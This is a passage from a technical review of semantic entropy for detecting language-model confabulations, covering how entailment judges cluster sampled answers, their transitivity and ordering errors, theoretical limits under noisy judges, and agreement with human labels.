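The total is the average cost within clusters plus the average cost between them. The program tries splitting or merging clusters and keeps a change if the total falls by more than 0.1.

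This can undo an early mistake, but the formula tends to favor merging. With the same ten answers, an entailment score of 1 for matching pairs, a neutral verdict between A and C, and a similarity of 0.8 between different wordings, clusters of 7 and 3 have a value of 1.025, where lower is better. A single cluster has a value of 0.275 if the missing average between clusters counts as zero. Separating two answers that the judge calls neutral adds the full penalty of 1, so the formula favors separation only where the judge finds contradictions. For A, B and C, the procedure therefore prefers the same clustering as connected components.

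When Tong and colleagues replaced the clustering step in ordinary semantic entropy with their own, detection AUROC rose by 0.016 to 0.173 in all six combinations of model and dataset setting. The replacement changed the signals, the thresholds and the grouping rule together, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them. They tested the final revision step separately, in their full method, and it added only 0.005 to 0.022.

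### Entailment graphs and global optimization

A decade before semantic entropy, Berant, Dagan and Goldberger (2012) enforced transitivity on a whole set of entailment decisions in *Learning Entailment Relations by Global Graph Structure Optimization*. They built graphs whose nodes are phrase patterns such as "X reduces blood pressure" and "X affects blood pressure". An arrow from one pattern to another means that the first entails the second. Patterns that entail each other form a group, the counterpart of a cluster.

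A classifier scored each possible arrow separately. Berant and colleagues then used integer linear programming, an optimization method with whole-number variables, to find the best-scoring transitive set of arrows. This performed 12–13% better than deciding each arrow separately or adding arrows step by step with a greedy method. In their setting, requiring consistency across the whole graph helped correct individual errors.

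The same idea works on the ten answers. Charge one point for every pair on which a grouping overrules the judge:

- A with B, and C apart, overrules the 6 matches between Bs and Cs.
- B with C, and A apart, overrules the 10 matches between As and Bs.
- A single cluster overrules the 15 separations between As and Cs.
- Three clusters overrule all 16 matches between different wordings.

The best grouping has clusters of 7 and 3, and its score is 0.611 whatever the order of the answers. Berant and colleagues proved their optimization problem NP-hard, which means that no known method solves large cases quickly, but ten answers can form only 115,975 groupings, and a computer can check them all. Most of the computation goes into getting the judge's verdict on every pair. Exhaustive search would be impractical for the pools of up to 250 answers in the experiments of Vashurin and colleagues, who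 still use the one-representative rule. If such a pool listed one model's answers first, that model's wordings would become the representatives for all the others.

A grouping can be consistent and still be wrong. In this example, the match between B and C is discarded because those wordings are the least common pair, which has little to do with whether they mean the same thing. Weighting each verdict by the classifier's confidence would use better evidence, if that confidence is reliable.

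Transitivity can fail even when every verdict is correct. Berant and colleagues point out that "X buys Y" entails "X acquires Y", and "X acquires Y" entails "X learns Y", but buying something does not entail learning it, because "acquire" has a different sense in each entailment. They therefore give each sense its own node. An answer can be ambiguous in the same way. "Washington" could match both "Washington, D.C." and "Washington State", and no grouping rule can determine which place the answer refers to.

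One response is to let an answer belong to several clusters. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses embeddings to give an answer that lies between two meanings partial membership of both. If each B in the example counted half towards A and half towards C, the clusters would have weights of 6 and 4, and the score would be 0.673 in any order. Kernel Language Entropy, described in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), uses no clusters. It links the answers in a graph weighted by graded entailment scores and computes an entropy from that graph. Both approaches avoid forcing B into one group, but errors in the similarity scores can still affect their results.

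### How often judges contradict themselves

The A/B/C pattern would matter little if judges rarely produced it. Wu and Last (2025), in *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels*, tested four NLI models, including the DeBERTa-large model trained on MNLI that several semantic-entropy programs use as their judge. They took premise and hypothesis pairs from standard collections and replaced one word of each hypothesis with its antonym. Each model then labelled the premise against both hypotheses, and the two hypotheses against each other in both directions. The test needs no human labels because it checks only whether each model's verdicts are consistent with one another.

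The violation closest to the A/B/C pattern occurs when a model judges that the premise entails the original hypothesis and that the two hypotheses entail each other, but not that the premise entails the altered hypothesis. The table gives the share of chains that each model broke in this way.

| Model | MNLI | SNLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large | 6.0% | 5.6% | 8.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 8.8% | 5.0% | 7.1% |
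| BART-large | 8.0% | 15.5% | 11.2% |
| ModernBERT | 9.9% | 19.4% | 11.5% |

On ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool classifiers, the rates ranged from 0 to 50%. These rates are unreliable because ANLI supplied only 801 altered sentences in total, and few of them met the conditions for this test.

In one of the broken chains, the premise describes a search for a girl who is "not at all fat". A model judged that this entails "not very fat" and that "not very fat" is equivalent to "not very thin", but then labelled the premise and "not very thin" a contradiction. The mistake is treating "not very fat" and "not very thin" as equivalent, which would cause the same problem as a B that links A and C.

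These rates don't measure how often ten sampled answers contain such a pattern. The antonyms make the test harder than ordinary paraphrases would, because it starts with pairs that a model equated despite the changed word. Wu and Last checked 100 such pairs from two of the models and judged many of the labels reasonable, because the swap didn't affect the relationship, but found about 20% mislabelled. The test also checks the link from the premise in only one direction, and it uses single sentences rather than answers with a question attached. It does show that the usual judge breaks transitivity on ordinary English, including sentences from the collection that supplied its training data.

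Another violation was more frequent. When the premise entailed the original hypothesis and that hypothesis contradicted the altered one, DeBERTa-large failed to find a contradiction between the premise and the altered hypothesis in 26.3% of the MNLI cases. Many of these failures may be harmless under the strict grouping rule, which separates both neutral and contradictory pairs. They are more worrying under the relaxed rule that Farquhar and colleagues used on biographies, because that rule lets a contradiction block a match that one-way entailment would otherwise allow.

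Prompted language models are inconsistent too. Contradiction should be symmetric, but *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that 49 of 495 contradiction verdicts on mathematical sentences did not hold in reverse. The paper gives the total as 5 times 93, which is 465, but the rate is about a tenth either way. The two-way test hides such asymmetries without correcting them. If the judge misses an entailment in just one direction, the strict rule produces a false split.

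Some evidence on the transitivity of prompted judges comes from a different task, choosing the better of two responses. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 0.020 for GPT-4o's preferences on a five-point scale. When judges ranked pairs of responses, reasoning step by step made them more accurate but less transitive. The rates don't carry over to entailment judges because preference is not equivalence, but the result shows that a more accurate judge is not necessarily more consistent.

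### Shuffling the answers

The direct test is to shuffle the answers, cluster them again and measure how much the entropy changes. No published study appears to report this. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Functional Entropy*, where they cluster computer programs instead of sentences. They group the programs with the usual greedy loop, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether two programs would give the same outputs for the same inputs. For 100 problems in each of four settings, they shuffled the ten sampled programs and recomputed the scores ten times.

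They report the range of AUROC over the ten runs, along with calibration and the correlation between runs, but not the change in entropy. They also include a useful control, the equivalence rate, which is the share of samples that the judge equates with the original response. This rate involves no clustering, so it can't depend on order, and any variation in it comes from the judge giving different verdicts on the same pair.

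| Language and answering model | AUROC range, functional entropy | AUROC range, equivalence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.89–0.94 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Python, GPT-4o-mini | 0.87–0.89 | 0.89–0.91 |
| SQL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71–0.74 | 0.64–0.69 |
| SQL, GPT-4o-mini | 0.80–0.83 | 0.74–0.80 |

In three of the four settings, the control varies at least as much as the entropy, so the judge's randomness could explain all the variation there. The exception is Python with Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model solved 91% of the full set of Python problems, so a sample of 100 would contain only about nine failures, and a changed score on one of them can shift the AUROC noticeably. Storing one verdict per pair and reusing it in every order would have isolated the effect of shuffling.

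The design also leaves out the main source of variation in the A/B/C example, which is the choice of first answer. Bouchard and colleagues always start the first cluster with the original response, which the model generates separately, and shuffle only the other ten. With the first answer fixed, the A/B/C score would not change. Their results are reassuring about AUROC for code when the first answer is fixed, but they provide little evidence about the usual procedure, in which any sample may come first.

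Averaging over many orders would remove the noise. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) does this for a measure of how varied a model's responses are, which also depends on their order. It uses 50 or 100 random permutations, after a comparison in which too few permutations put neighbouring test cases in the wrong order. For semantic entropy, averaging would take little extra computation once the verdicts on all 45 pairs are stored, because regrouping the answers needs no further calls to the judge. In the A/B/C example, the average would settle at 0.513, which is not the correct score under any of the four readings of the wordings.

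## Mathematical results: how judge errors limit the estimate of entropy

Averaging the score over many orderings of the answers makes it stable but does not remove the judge's errors. How much an error distorts the score depends on the true grouping of the answers.

### One mistake among ten answers

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* calls the discrete score a plug-in estimator because it uses each cluster's share of the sampled answers directly as that cluster's probability. The entailment judge's mistakes are therefore carried into the score uncorrected.

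| True groups | Mistake | Correct score | Reported score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 10 | One answer split off | 0 | 0.325 | +0.325 |
| 5 and 5 | One answer split off | 0.693 | 0.943 | +0.250 |
| 5 and 5 | The two groups merged | 0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| 9 and 1 | The two groups merged | 0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| Ten groups of 1 | Two answers merged | 2.303 | 2.164 | −0.139 |

A judge can merge two groups of five answers because of a single confusion rather than five separate mistakes. If five answers read "Paris" and five read "Rome", a judge that treats the two wordings as equivalent once will normally do so every time.

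A judge might recognize 90% of the pairs that share a meaning and wrongly equate 5% of the pairs that don't, with independent errors. If all ten answers mean the same thing, this judge can only make false splits, and it gets all nine of the loop's comparisons right with probability $0.9^9$, or 39%. In the other 61% of cases, a perfectly consistent model gets an entropy score of at least 0.325.

If all ten answers differ, only false merges are possible, and the probability that all 45 comparisons are correct is $0.95^{45}$, about 10%. The judge therefore gets more of these sets wrong, but one false merge still leaves the score at 2.16, which any sensible threshold would flag. The same two error rates make a model that is certain look uncertain but have little effect on the score of a model that is guessing.

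### A model of a noisy judge

The clustering loop is only one way to use a judge's verdicts. Two papers from 2026 study how well any method could estimate entropy, given the judge's error rates. Liu and colleagues consider errors that depend on which pair of answers is being judged, and *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy from Weak Pairwise Judgments* (Yu and Liu, 2026) considers rare meanings. The papers share an author and a basic model.

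In that model, an answer can have one of $K$ meanings, with unknown probabilities $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$. Each of $n$ sampled answers has a hidden meaning. The judge compares every pair once and returns $A_{ij} = 1$ for "equivalent" or 0 for "not equivalent". For answers with meanings $a$ and $b$,

$$P(A_{ij} = 1) = q + \Delta M_{ab}.$$

Here $q$ is a baseline probability, $M$ is a symmetric table of numbers, and $\Delta$ sets how strongly the verdicts depend on the meanings. Two kinds of probability follow from the formula:

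- Sensitivity, $q + \Delta M_{aa}$, is the probability that the judge recognizes two answers that both have meaning $a$.
- The false-equivalence probability, $q + \Delta M_{ab}$ with $a \neq b$, is the probability that it equates two different meanings.

In the simplest case, the errors are uniform, with sensitivity $q + \Delta$ for every meaning and false equivalence $q$ for every pair of meanings. More realistically, false equivalence depends on the pair, because a judge confuses KRAS G12C with KRAS G12D more often than it confuses either with an unrelated protein.

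The model also assumes that the researcher knows $q$, $\Delta$ and $M$, and that the verdicts are independent once the meanings are fixed. Only $\theta$ is unknown, and the goal is to estimate its entropy $H(\theta)$.

The papers measure difficulty by the minimax risk,

$$R_n^* = \inf_{\hat H}\, \sup_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(\hat H - H(\theta))^2\big].$$

The worst-case error of an estimation method $\hat H$ is its average squared error on the distribution of meanings where that error is largest. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve. A better clustering rule therefore can't improve a slow minimax rate.

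### Estimating entropy without clusters

For uniform errors, Yu and Liu give a method that never assigns an answer to a cluster. It starts by rescaling every verdict:

$$X_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij} - q}{\Delta}.$$

A single $X_{ij}$ is noisy, but it averages 1 for pairs that share a meaning and 0 for pairs that don't. Its mean over all pairs therefore estimates $P_2 = \sum_a \theta_a^2$, the probability that two random answers share a meaning. For three answers, the method multiplies the values for two pairs that have an answer in common, as in $X_{12}X_{23}$. That product averages 1 if all three answers share a meaning and 0 otherwise, so it estimates $P_3 = \sum_a \theta_a^3$.

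With at most three meanings, $P_2$ and $P_3$ determine the probabilities. If $P_2 = 0.38$ and $P_3 = 0.16$, the probabilities are the roots of

$$z^3 - z^2 + 0.31z - 0.03 = 0,$$

which are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.03. Noise can produce values that no distribution could have, in which case the method moves to the nearest possible ones. More meanings require products over more answers, linked without loops. Mathematicians call such a pattern a tree. Four answers can be linked in 16 ways, and the method averages over all of them, because using only the four star-shaped patterns would make the leading part of the variance four times as large.

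The order of the answers has no effect because every pair counts equally. The judge's errors also cancel on average. If ten answers share one meaning and the judge matches 90% of same-meaning pairs and 5% of different-meaning pairs, the expected share of matching pairs is 0.90, which gives the correct value of $(0.90 - 0.05)/0.85 = 1$. Random variation in the 45 verdicts moves the estimate by about 0.05. If there were at most two meanings, an estimate of 0.95 would imply an entropy of about 0.12, whereas the loop gives at least 0.325 in most such cases.

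Yu and Liu also mention an earlier method that applies spectral clustering to the noisy verdicts, grouping the answers from the whole table of pairwise links. Its guarantee, unlike the tree method's, applies only where few answers end up in the wrong group.

### Three meanings and a weak judge

The main theorems concern weak judges, for which $n\Delta^2$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. This quantity roughly measures how much information all the verdicts on one answer give about its meaning. The table gives the order of the minimax risk for three meanings. The last column uses 1,000 answers and $\Delta = 0.015$ and ignores the unknown constants, so its figures only illustrate the formulas.

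| What the estimator has to work with | Order of the squared risk | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| The meanings themselves | $1/n$ | 0.001 |
| Verdicts with uniform errors | $(n^3\Delta^4)^{-1/2}$ | 0.14 |
| Verdicts whose false-equivalence probability depends on the pair | $(n^4\Delta^6)^{-1/3}$ | 0.44 |
| Verdicts whose sensitivity depends on the meaning, with one false-equivalence probability | $(n^5\Delta^8)^{-1/5}$ | 0.83 |

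The entropy of three meanings is at most 1.10, so a squared error of 0.83 would make the estimate nearly worthless. Liu and colleagues prove the pair-dependent rate for a broad class of judges, with an extra term for some of them. They report the rate for varying sensitivity from a companion paper.

More answers help only if their number grows fast enough as the judge gets weaker. With uniform errors, $n$ must grow faster than $\Delta^{-4/3}$, which is about 460 when $\Delta = 0.01$. At the same $\Delta$, the figure is 1,000 for some judges with pair-dependent errors, and about 1,600 for other such judges and for judges with varying sensitivity. These figures again leave out the constants.

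All of these are well below $\Delta^{-2}$, or 10,000, the scale at which the verdicts start to reveal the meanings of individual answers. Yu and Liu report that when the judge is weaker than that, no method can identify an answer's meaning better than always guessing the most common one, even if it is given the meanings of all the other answers. Clustering must then fail, but the entropy can sometimes still be estimated, because it depends only on the proportions of the meanings and not on which answer has which meaning.

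### Why different entropies can look alike

A case with two meanings shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a judge recognizes 90% of the pairs in which both answers have meaning A, but only 50% of those in which both have meaning B, perhaps because B has more possible wordings. It equates A with B 10% of the time. If A has probability $\theta$, the expected share of matching pairs is

$$0.1 + 0.8\,\theta^2 + 0.4\,(1-\theta)^2.$$

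The share of matching pairs is lowest at $\theta = 1/3$ and rises equally on both sides. A model that gives A 43.3% of the time (entropy 0.684) and one that gives it 23.3% of the time (entropy 0.543) therefore both produce 37.9% matching pairs. This share can't distinguish the two models, even with an unlimited number of answers and exact knowledge of the judge.

At $\theta = 1/3$, every answer matches a random other answer with the same probability, 36.7%, whatever its meaning. Liu and colleagues call this the equitable point. Raising $\theta$ slightly from this point has almost the same effect on the verdict statistics as lowering it slightly, but one change raises the entropy and the other lowers it.

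Finer statistics can separate such models. For example, the variation among answers in how often each matches the rest distinguishes 43.3% from 23.3%. But statistics that combine more verdicts are noisier when the judge is weak.

This also explains why the pair-dependent rate is better than the rate for varying sensitivity alone, even though the pair-dependent judge is more complicated. When only sensitivity varies, there is a circle of small departures from the equitable point that all look the same to a first approximation. Known differences in false equivalence break most of that symmetry and leave only mirror images, which differ in statistics on four answers.

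Pair-dependent errors bring a different problem, since two distributions can look alike without being close to each other. Liu and colleagues construct a judge for which this happens:

| | Meaning 1 | Meaning 2 | Meaning 3 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.4% | 71.5% | 27.1% | 0.654 |
| Another model | 15.8% | 0.8% | 83.4% | 0.483 |

These two models don't even share a most common answer. With $q = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the judge recognizes 57.5% to 60% of same-meaning pairs and equates 47% to 52% of the others. It then declares 55.6% of pairs equivalent for both models. All the tree statistics on up to four answers have equal averages too, and it takes trees of five to separate the models. (Loops of verdicts could help as well, but they carry very little information when the judge is weak.)

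Similar examples are common among random judges. Liu and colleagues generated 200 judges at random, and 168 met the conditions of their theorem. Of these, 125 had at least one pair of distributions with different entropies that statistics on four answers could not distinguish. These judges were random tables of numbers, though, and real judges may be more or less prone to the problem.

### Rare meanings

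A rare meaning contributes far more to the entropy than to the number of matches. A meaning with probability 0.02 adds 0.078 to the entropy, but only 0.0004 to the probability that two answers agree and 0.000008 to the probability that three do. A method that works from matches has to recover the meaning's contribution to the entropy from these two much smaller contributions.

Yu and Liu show that, for a weak judge with uniform errors, the number of meanings that may be rare sets the rate. They call a meaning rare if its probability is below a fixed threshold. With at most $K$ meanings, let

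$$N = n^K\Delta^{2K-2}.$$

The squared risk is then of the following order:

| Meanings that may be rare | Order of the squared risk |
|---|---|
| None | $N^{-1}$ |
| One | $N^{-1}\log^2 N$ |
| $s$, where $s$ is at least 2 | $N^{-1/s}$ |

Cutting the squared error to a tenth requires multiplying $N$ by 10 if no meaning is rare, by 100 if two may be rare, and by 10,000 if four may be. The exponent arises because, when $s$ meanings each have a probability of about $\varepsilon$, changing those probabilities can change the entropy by about $\varepsilon$ but the match statistics by only about $\varepsilon^s$.

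One tree-based method achieves all of these rates without needing the number of rare meanings as an input. The worst-case guarantee is slowest when a model has one dominant answer and a few stray ones. This is inconvenient for anyone trying to detect confabulations, because the stray answers are the ones they want to count.

### Ten answers and a real judge

Current practice is far from the weak regime. With ten answers and a gap of 0.85 between sensitivity and false equivalence, $n\Delta^2$ is $10 \times 0.85^2$, or about 7. With ten answers, it would fall to 0.1 only if the gap were 0.1, as with a judge that labels 55% of same-meaning pairs and 45% of other pairs equivalent. Yu and Liu checked their variance formulas in simulations with 200 to 800 answers and gaps of roughly 0.01 to 0.03. Nobody would knowingly use a judge that weak, so the slow rates in the tables don't predict the error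 of a published semantic entropy score.

Yu and Liu's upper bounds cover strong judges, but they are too loose to be useful with ten answers. For the 90% and 5% judge and three meanings, their variance bound allows the estimate of $P_3$ to have a standard deviation of 0.56, although $P_3$ itself must lie between 0.11 and 1. The actual variation may be much smaller. With a judge this strong, the small sample also seriously limits the estimate, because ten answers can miss a meaning.

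The assumption of independent errors is a bigger obstacle. Suppose all ten answers mean the same, five in one wording and five in another, and the judge accepts identical texts but always rejects the mixed pairs. Only 20 of the 45 pairs match. The correction for a judge that accepts 90% of pairs with the same meaning and 5% of pairs with different meanings turns that share into 0.46. This value is impossible with two meanings, so the tree method returns the nearest possible value, 0.5, which gives two equally likely meanings and an entropy of 0.693. The loop makes the same mistake. Averaging many verdicts removes independent errors, but the 25 wrong verdicts here all repeat one error. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established their upper or lower bound for dependent verdicts.

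The error rates are also unknown. A researcher can measure a judge's average rates on labelled pairs, but the pair-dependent method needs a table of six probabilities for three meanings, and the meanings change with every question. A table for the possible targets of sotorasib is useless for a question about a launch date. If researchers labelled enough sampled answers to build a new table for each question, they could compute the entropy from those labels without the judge. Liu and colleagues do not analyze what happens when the table is slightly wrong.

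Even for strong judges, average accuracy isn't enough to correct a score. Suppose half of all answer pairs share a meaning. One judge misses 20% of these pairs but never equates answers with different meanings. Another recognizes all of them but wrongly equates 20% of the pairs that differ in meaning. Both judges are 90% accurate, but the first labels 40% of pairs equivalent and the second labels 60%, so their scores need corrections in opposite directions.

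Knowing the average sensitivity and the average false-equivalence probability separately is better, but the entropy estimate can still be wrong for a particular question. If a judge recognizes every match between short answers and 80% of those between long ones, its average sensitivity may be 90%. If a model gives long answers that all have the same meaning, and the false-equivalence probability is 5%, the expected share of matches is 0.80. The usual correction raises this to 0.88. With two possible meanings, that implies an entropy of 0.23, although the true entropy is zero.

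## Comparisons with human labels: how often judges group answers correctly

Correcting for a judge's mistakes requires knowing how often it makes them. To measure this, people read pairs of answers and decide whether the two mean the same thing. The best-known checks of this kind are small, and a single accuracy percentage can hide errors that change the entropy score.

### The original check

Kuhn and colleagues hand-labelled 300 samples for each of their two datasets, using answers from a 13-billion-parameter model. The DeBERTa classifier agreed with their labels on 92.7% of samples for TriviaQA and 95.3% for CoQA. The CoQA figure comes from the appendix. The main text gives 95.5%, which is presumably an error because no whole number of correct verdicts out of 300 produces it. Given sampling error alone, the true agreement rate for TriviaQA could be anywhere from about 89% to 95%.

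This check was sensible in 2023, when Kuhn and colleagues knew of no earlier use of two-way entailment to match answers to questions. They released the labels, but they didn't report false splits and false merges separately or give the share of samples in which the answers meant the same thing.

In the CoQA experiment, the labels marking answers as right or wrong contained more errors than the judge's verdicts did. Kuhn and colleagues needed these labels to compute AUROC, and assigned them by measuring how much wording an answer shared with a reference answer. On 200 hand-checked answers per dataset, this rule agreed with a person 96% of the time on TriviaQA but only 89% of the time on CoQA.

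### When the answers stop making sense

At a sampling temperature of 1.5, where many answers were jumbled, the judge's accuracy fell to 61%. That figure is based on 100 labels, so the true value could be anywhere from about 51% to 70%.

Detection also suffered at high temperatures on CoQA, where semantic entropy fell behind length-normalized entropy, the entropy over whole answers with each log-probability divided by the answer's length. That measure doesn't use a judge, so the judge's errors don't affect it. Kuhn and colleagues attribute the result to the clustering, and add that the probabilities of the nonsensical answers still gave some indication of whether the model would be right. At a temperature of 0.5, semantic entropy was ahead, and on TriviaQA it stayed ahead at high temperatures.

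Their explanation is plausible, although the human labels must also be less reliable here, since there may be no fact about whether two incoherent answers mean the same thing. A judge's accuracy applies to the kind of answer it was tested on and can fall sharply when the answers change. The temperature of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used is less worrying than it sounds, because they worked with newer models and sampled only from the 50 most probable tokens and, within those, from the ones that make up the top 90% of the probability.

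### Human agreement and detection as separate criteria

Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 partly for its agreement with human raters, but they leave the comparison to a supplement. The article doesn't give the agreement rate, the number of labelled pairs or a measure of agreement among the raters. It therefore supports the choice of GPT-3.5 but provides no error rate for correcting scores.

They chose DeBERTa for the biographies based on detection results instead. That is a reasonable way to build a detector, but good detection on the biographies is not evidence that DeBERTa groups answers as a person would.

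### What accuracy over pairs leaves out

A judge can score well simply because most pairs are easy. Kuhn and colleagues' cluster counts, from their larger 30-billion-parameter model, give a rough idea of how easy. Averaged over right and wrong answers, ten CoQA answers formed about 1.36 clusters, so at least 80% of all pairs must have shared a cluster, however the answers were distributed. If the 300 labelled samples were a random draw from similar pairs, a judge that always said "same" would have scored roughly 80% or better. On TriviaQA, the same reasoning gives a range of 29% to 79%.

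Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

If 80% of the CoQA pairs meant the same and the judge also accepted 80%, $p_e$ would be 0.68 and an accuracy of 95.3% would give a kappa of 0.85. If both shares were 95%, the same accuracy would give a kappa of only 0.51. The published percentage is therefore consistent with either excellent or mediocre agreement.

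Errors also accumulate over a question. If errors were independent, the loop would split 35% of the sets in which all ten answers mean the same thing when the judge is 95.3% accurate, and about half when it is 92.7% accurate. The actual rate on CoQA was evidently lower. Questions that the model answered correctly had 1.27 clusters on average, so at most 27% of them had more than one cluster, including those whose answers really differed in meaning. This is probably because many answers were identical strings, which a classifier rarely gets wrong, and because the errors were concentrated in a few difficult questions.

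### Scoring a whole grouping

Another method is to compare the judge's finished clusters with a person's. Suppose that of ten answers, eight mean Paris, one means Rome and one means London. Of the 45 pairs of answers, 28 share a meaning, and the correct discrete score is 0.64. Three measures of agreement are common.

Pair agreement is the share of pairs that the judge and the person treat alike, whether together or apart.

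The Fowlkes–Mallows index (FMI) ignores the pairs that both keep apart. It combines precision, the share of the judge's matches that are right, with recall, the share of the true matches that the judge finds:

$$\mathrm{FMI} = \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}.$$

Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much an answer's cluster in one grouping reveals about its cluster in the other. In its most common form,

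$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(U;V)}{H(U) + H(V)},$$

where $U$ and $V$ are the two groupings, $H$ is the entropy of each, and $I$ is the information they share. FMI and NMI both equal 1 when the groupings are identical.

| What the judge does | Wrong pairs | Pair agreement | FMI | NMI | Entropy score (correct: 0.64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits off one Paris answer | 7 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
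| Puts Rome with Paris | 8 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Puts Rome with London | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Puts everything together | 17 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps everything apart | 28 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.43 | 2.30 |

One wrong comparison with a representative can produce each of the top three rows. The number of wrong pairs differs because a misplaced answer forms a wrong pair with every member of the cluster it should have joined, or of the one it joined by mistake. Splitting off a Paris answer and putting Rome with Paris reduce pair agreement by almost the same amount, but the split raises the entropy score by 0.30 and the merge lowers it by 0.31.

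FMI penalizes false merges less than false splits, because a judge that accepts every pair finds all the true matches. NMI does the opposite, because membership in a small pure cluster still determines an answer's meaning. The bottom two rows give the extreme cases, where a judge that never separates answers gets an FMI of 0.79 here and one that never matches them gets an NMI of 0.43.

### A test with 100 answers per question

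*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, by McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, applies all three measures to a much larger set of labels. GPT-4-turbo wrote questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and a person removed duplicates and unsuitable questions, leaving 131. GPT-4o-mini then answered each question 100 times, and one annotator sorted the answers by meaning.

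McCabe and colleagues tested two judges. One was GPT-4o-mini, which had also written the answers, with the prompt from Farquhar and colleagues. The other was a DeBERTa-v3 classifier that received the answers without the question. The table gives averages over questions, separately for those where the annotator found several meanings among the answers and those where the annotator found only one.

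| Questions | Judge | Pair agreement | FMI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several meanings | Prompted GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Several meanings | NLI classifier | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| One meaning | Prompted GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| One meaning | NLI classifier | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.61 |

On questions whose answers had several meanings, the judges have nearly equal pair agreement, but the prompted model's NMI is 0.08 higher. One explanation is that the prompted model separates answers more readily, which raises NMI when the meanings differ and lowers it only slightly when they don't. Its lower pair agreement on questions with one meaning fits this explanation, because false splits are the only possible mistake there. Averages can't prove the explanation, but separate counts of false splits and false merges would have shown whether it is correct.

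The judges' agreement of 0.84 is also less impressive than it looks, because a simpler method that uses no entailment judge can score about as well. McCabe and colleagues tested several such methods, including DBSCAN, which groups answers whose embeddings lie within a chosen distance of one another. On the questions with several meanings, DBSCAN with a distance of 0.075 reached an FMI of 0.87, better than either judge. With a distance of 0.15, its FMI was still 0.79, only 0.05 below the judges', but its NMI was only 0.27, which suggests that it merged nearly all the answers and ignored most differences in meaning.

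The figures for questions whose answers all share one meaning need more caution. If the annotator put all the answers in one cluster, that clustering has no information to share with the judge's, so the usual convention sets NMI to 1 if the judge also found a single cluster and to 0 otherwise. An average of 0.71 would then mean that the prompted model grouped the answers to 71% of these questions exactly right, against 61% for the classifier, even though the classifier made fewer errors on pairs of answers. That could happen if the classifier often split off a single answer, while the prompted model made fewer but much larger splits.

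The DBSCAN results cast doubt on this reading. Increasing the distance should merge more answers, which should only improve the clustering of answers to a question with one meaning. But when McCabe and colleagues increased it from 0.1 to 0.15, NMI on the supposed one-meaning questions fell from 0.51 to 0.25 and pair agreement fell from 0.80 to 0.76. The drop might be due to unusual handling of outliers, or to some questions with several meanings being placed in the wrong columns. The comparison on questions with several meanings is safer to rely on.

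McCabe and colleagues then used the classifier without the question in all their experiments, because it performed about as well as the prompted model and cost less. Their labels support that choice for short answers to questions of this kind, but they don't show how much omitting the question would reduce accuracy when a model mixes fragments with full sentences.

### How much agreement is possible

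With a single annotator, every disagreement between the judge and that person counts as the judge's error, even though two people would also have disagreed in some of those cases.

*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) analyzes 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels for each pair. In one pair, the premise is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the hypothesis is that some of them are very unhelpful. 25 annotators chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction, so any judge's label for this pair has at most a 49% chance of matching that of a randomly chosen annotator.

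The clustering loop needs less than a full label, however. Under the strict rule, neutral and contradiction both keep answers apart, so the 49 and the 26 are on the same side, and the best possible agreement rises to 75%. The same calculation works for all eight examples that Choi prints:

| What the judge has to predict | Best possible agreement with a random annotator, averaged over the eight examples |
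|---|---|
| Entailment, neutral or contradiction | 61% |
| Entailment or not | 87% |

These are not estimates for ordinary answers, because Choi chose the examples as illustrations and ChaosNLI contains only pairs on which three of the five original annotators had agreed. The two-way test also requires a judgment in each direction, and people can disagree on either one. But the calculation shows that much of the well-known disagreement over NLI labels is about neutral versus contradiction. That distinction makes no difference to strict clustering, but it matters under the relaxed rule for biographies, which treats the two labels differently.

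More annotators would give a steadier majority label but would not remove the disagreement. Choi cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which it persisted as the number of annotators grew. Disputed pairs are also hard to spot in advance, because negation, quantifiers and similar features explained only a few percent of the variation between pairs. Another dataset that Choi uses, VariErr, adds a second round of annotation to tell mistaken labels from differences of opinion. The same design would suit sampled answers, because it would show which of a judge's apparent errors a second person would defend.

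Most pairs of answers are probably easier than these. Individual labels in the MNLI collection matched the majority label 88.7% of the time, whereas Kuhn and colleagues' classifier matched their labels on 95.3% of the CoQA samples. Annotators who disagree over answers most likely differ on how much detail matters, as in the BSkyB example. An annotator who requires only the year would disagree with one who requires the day on every such pair, and both could defend their labels.

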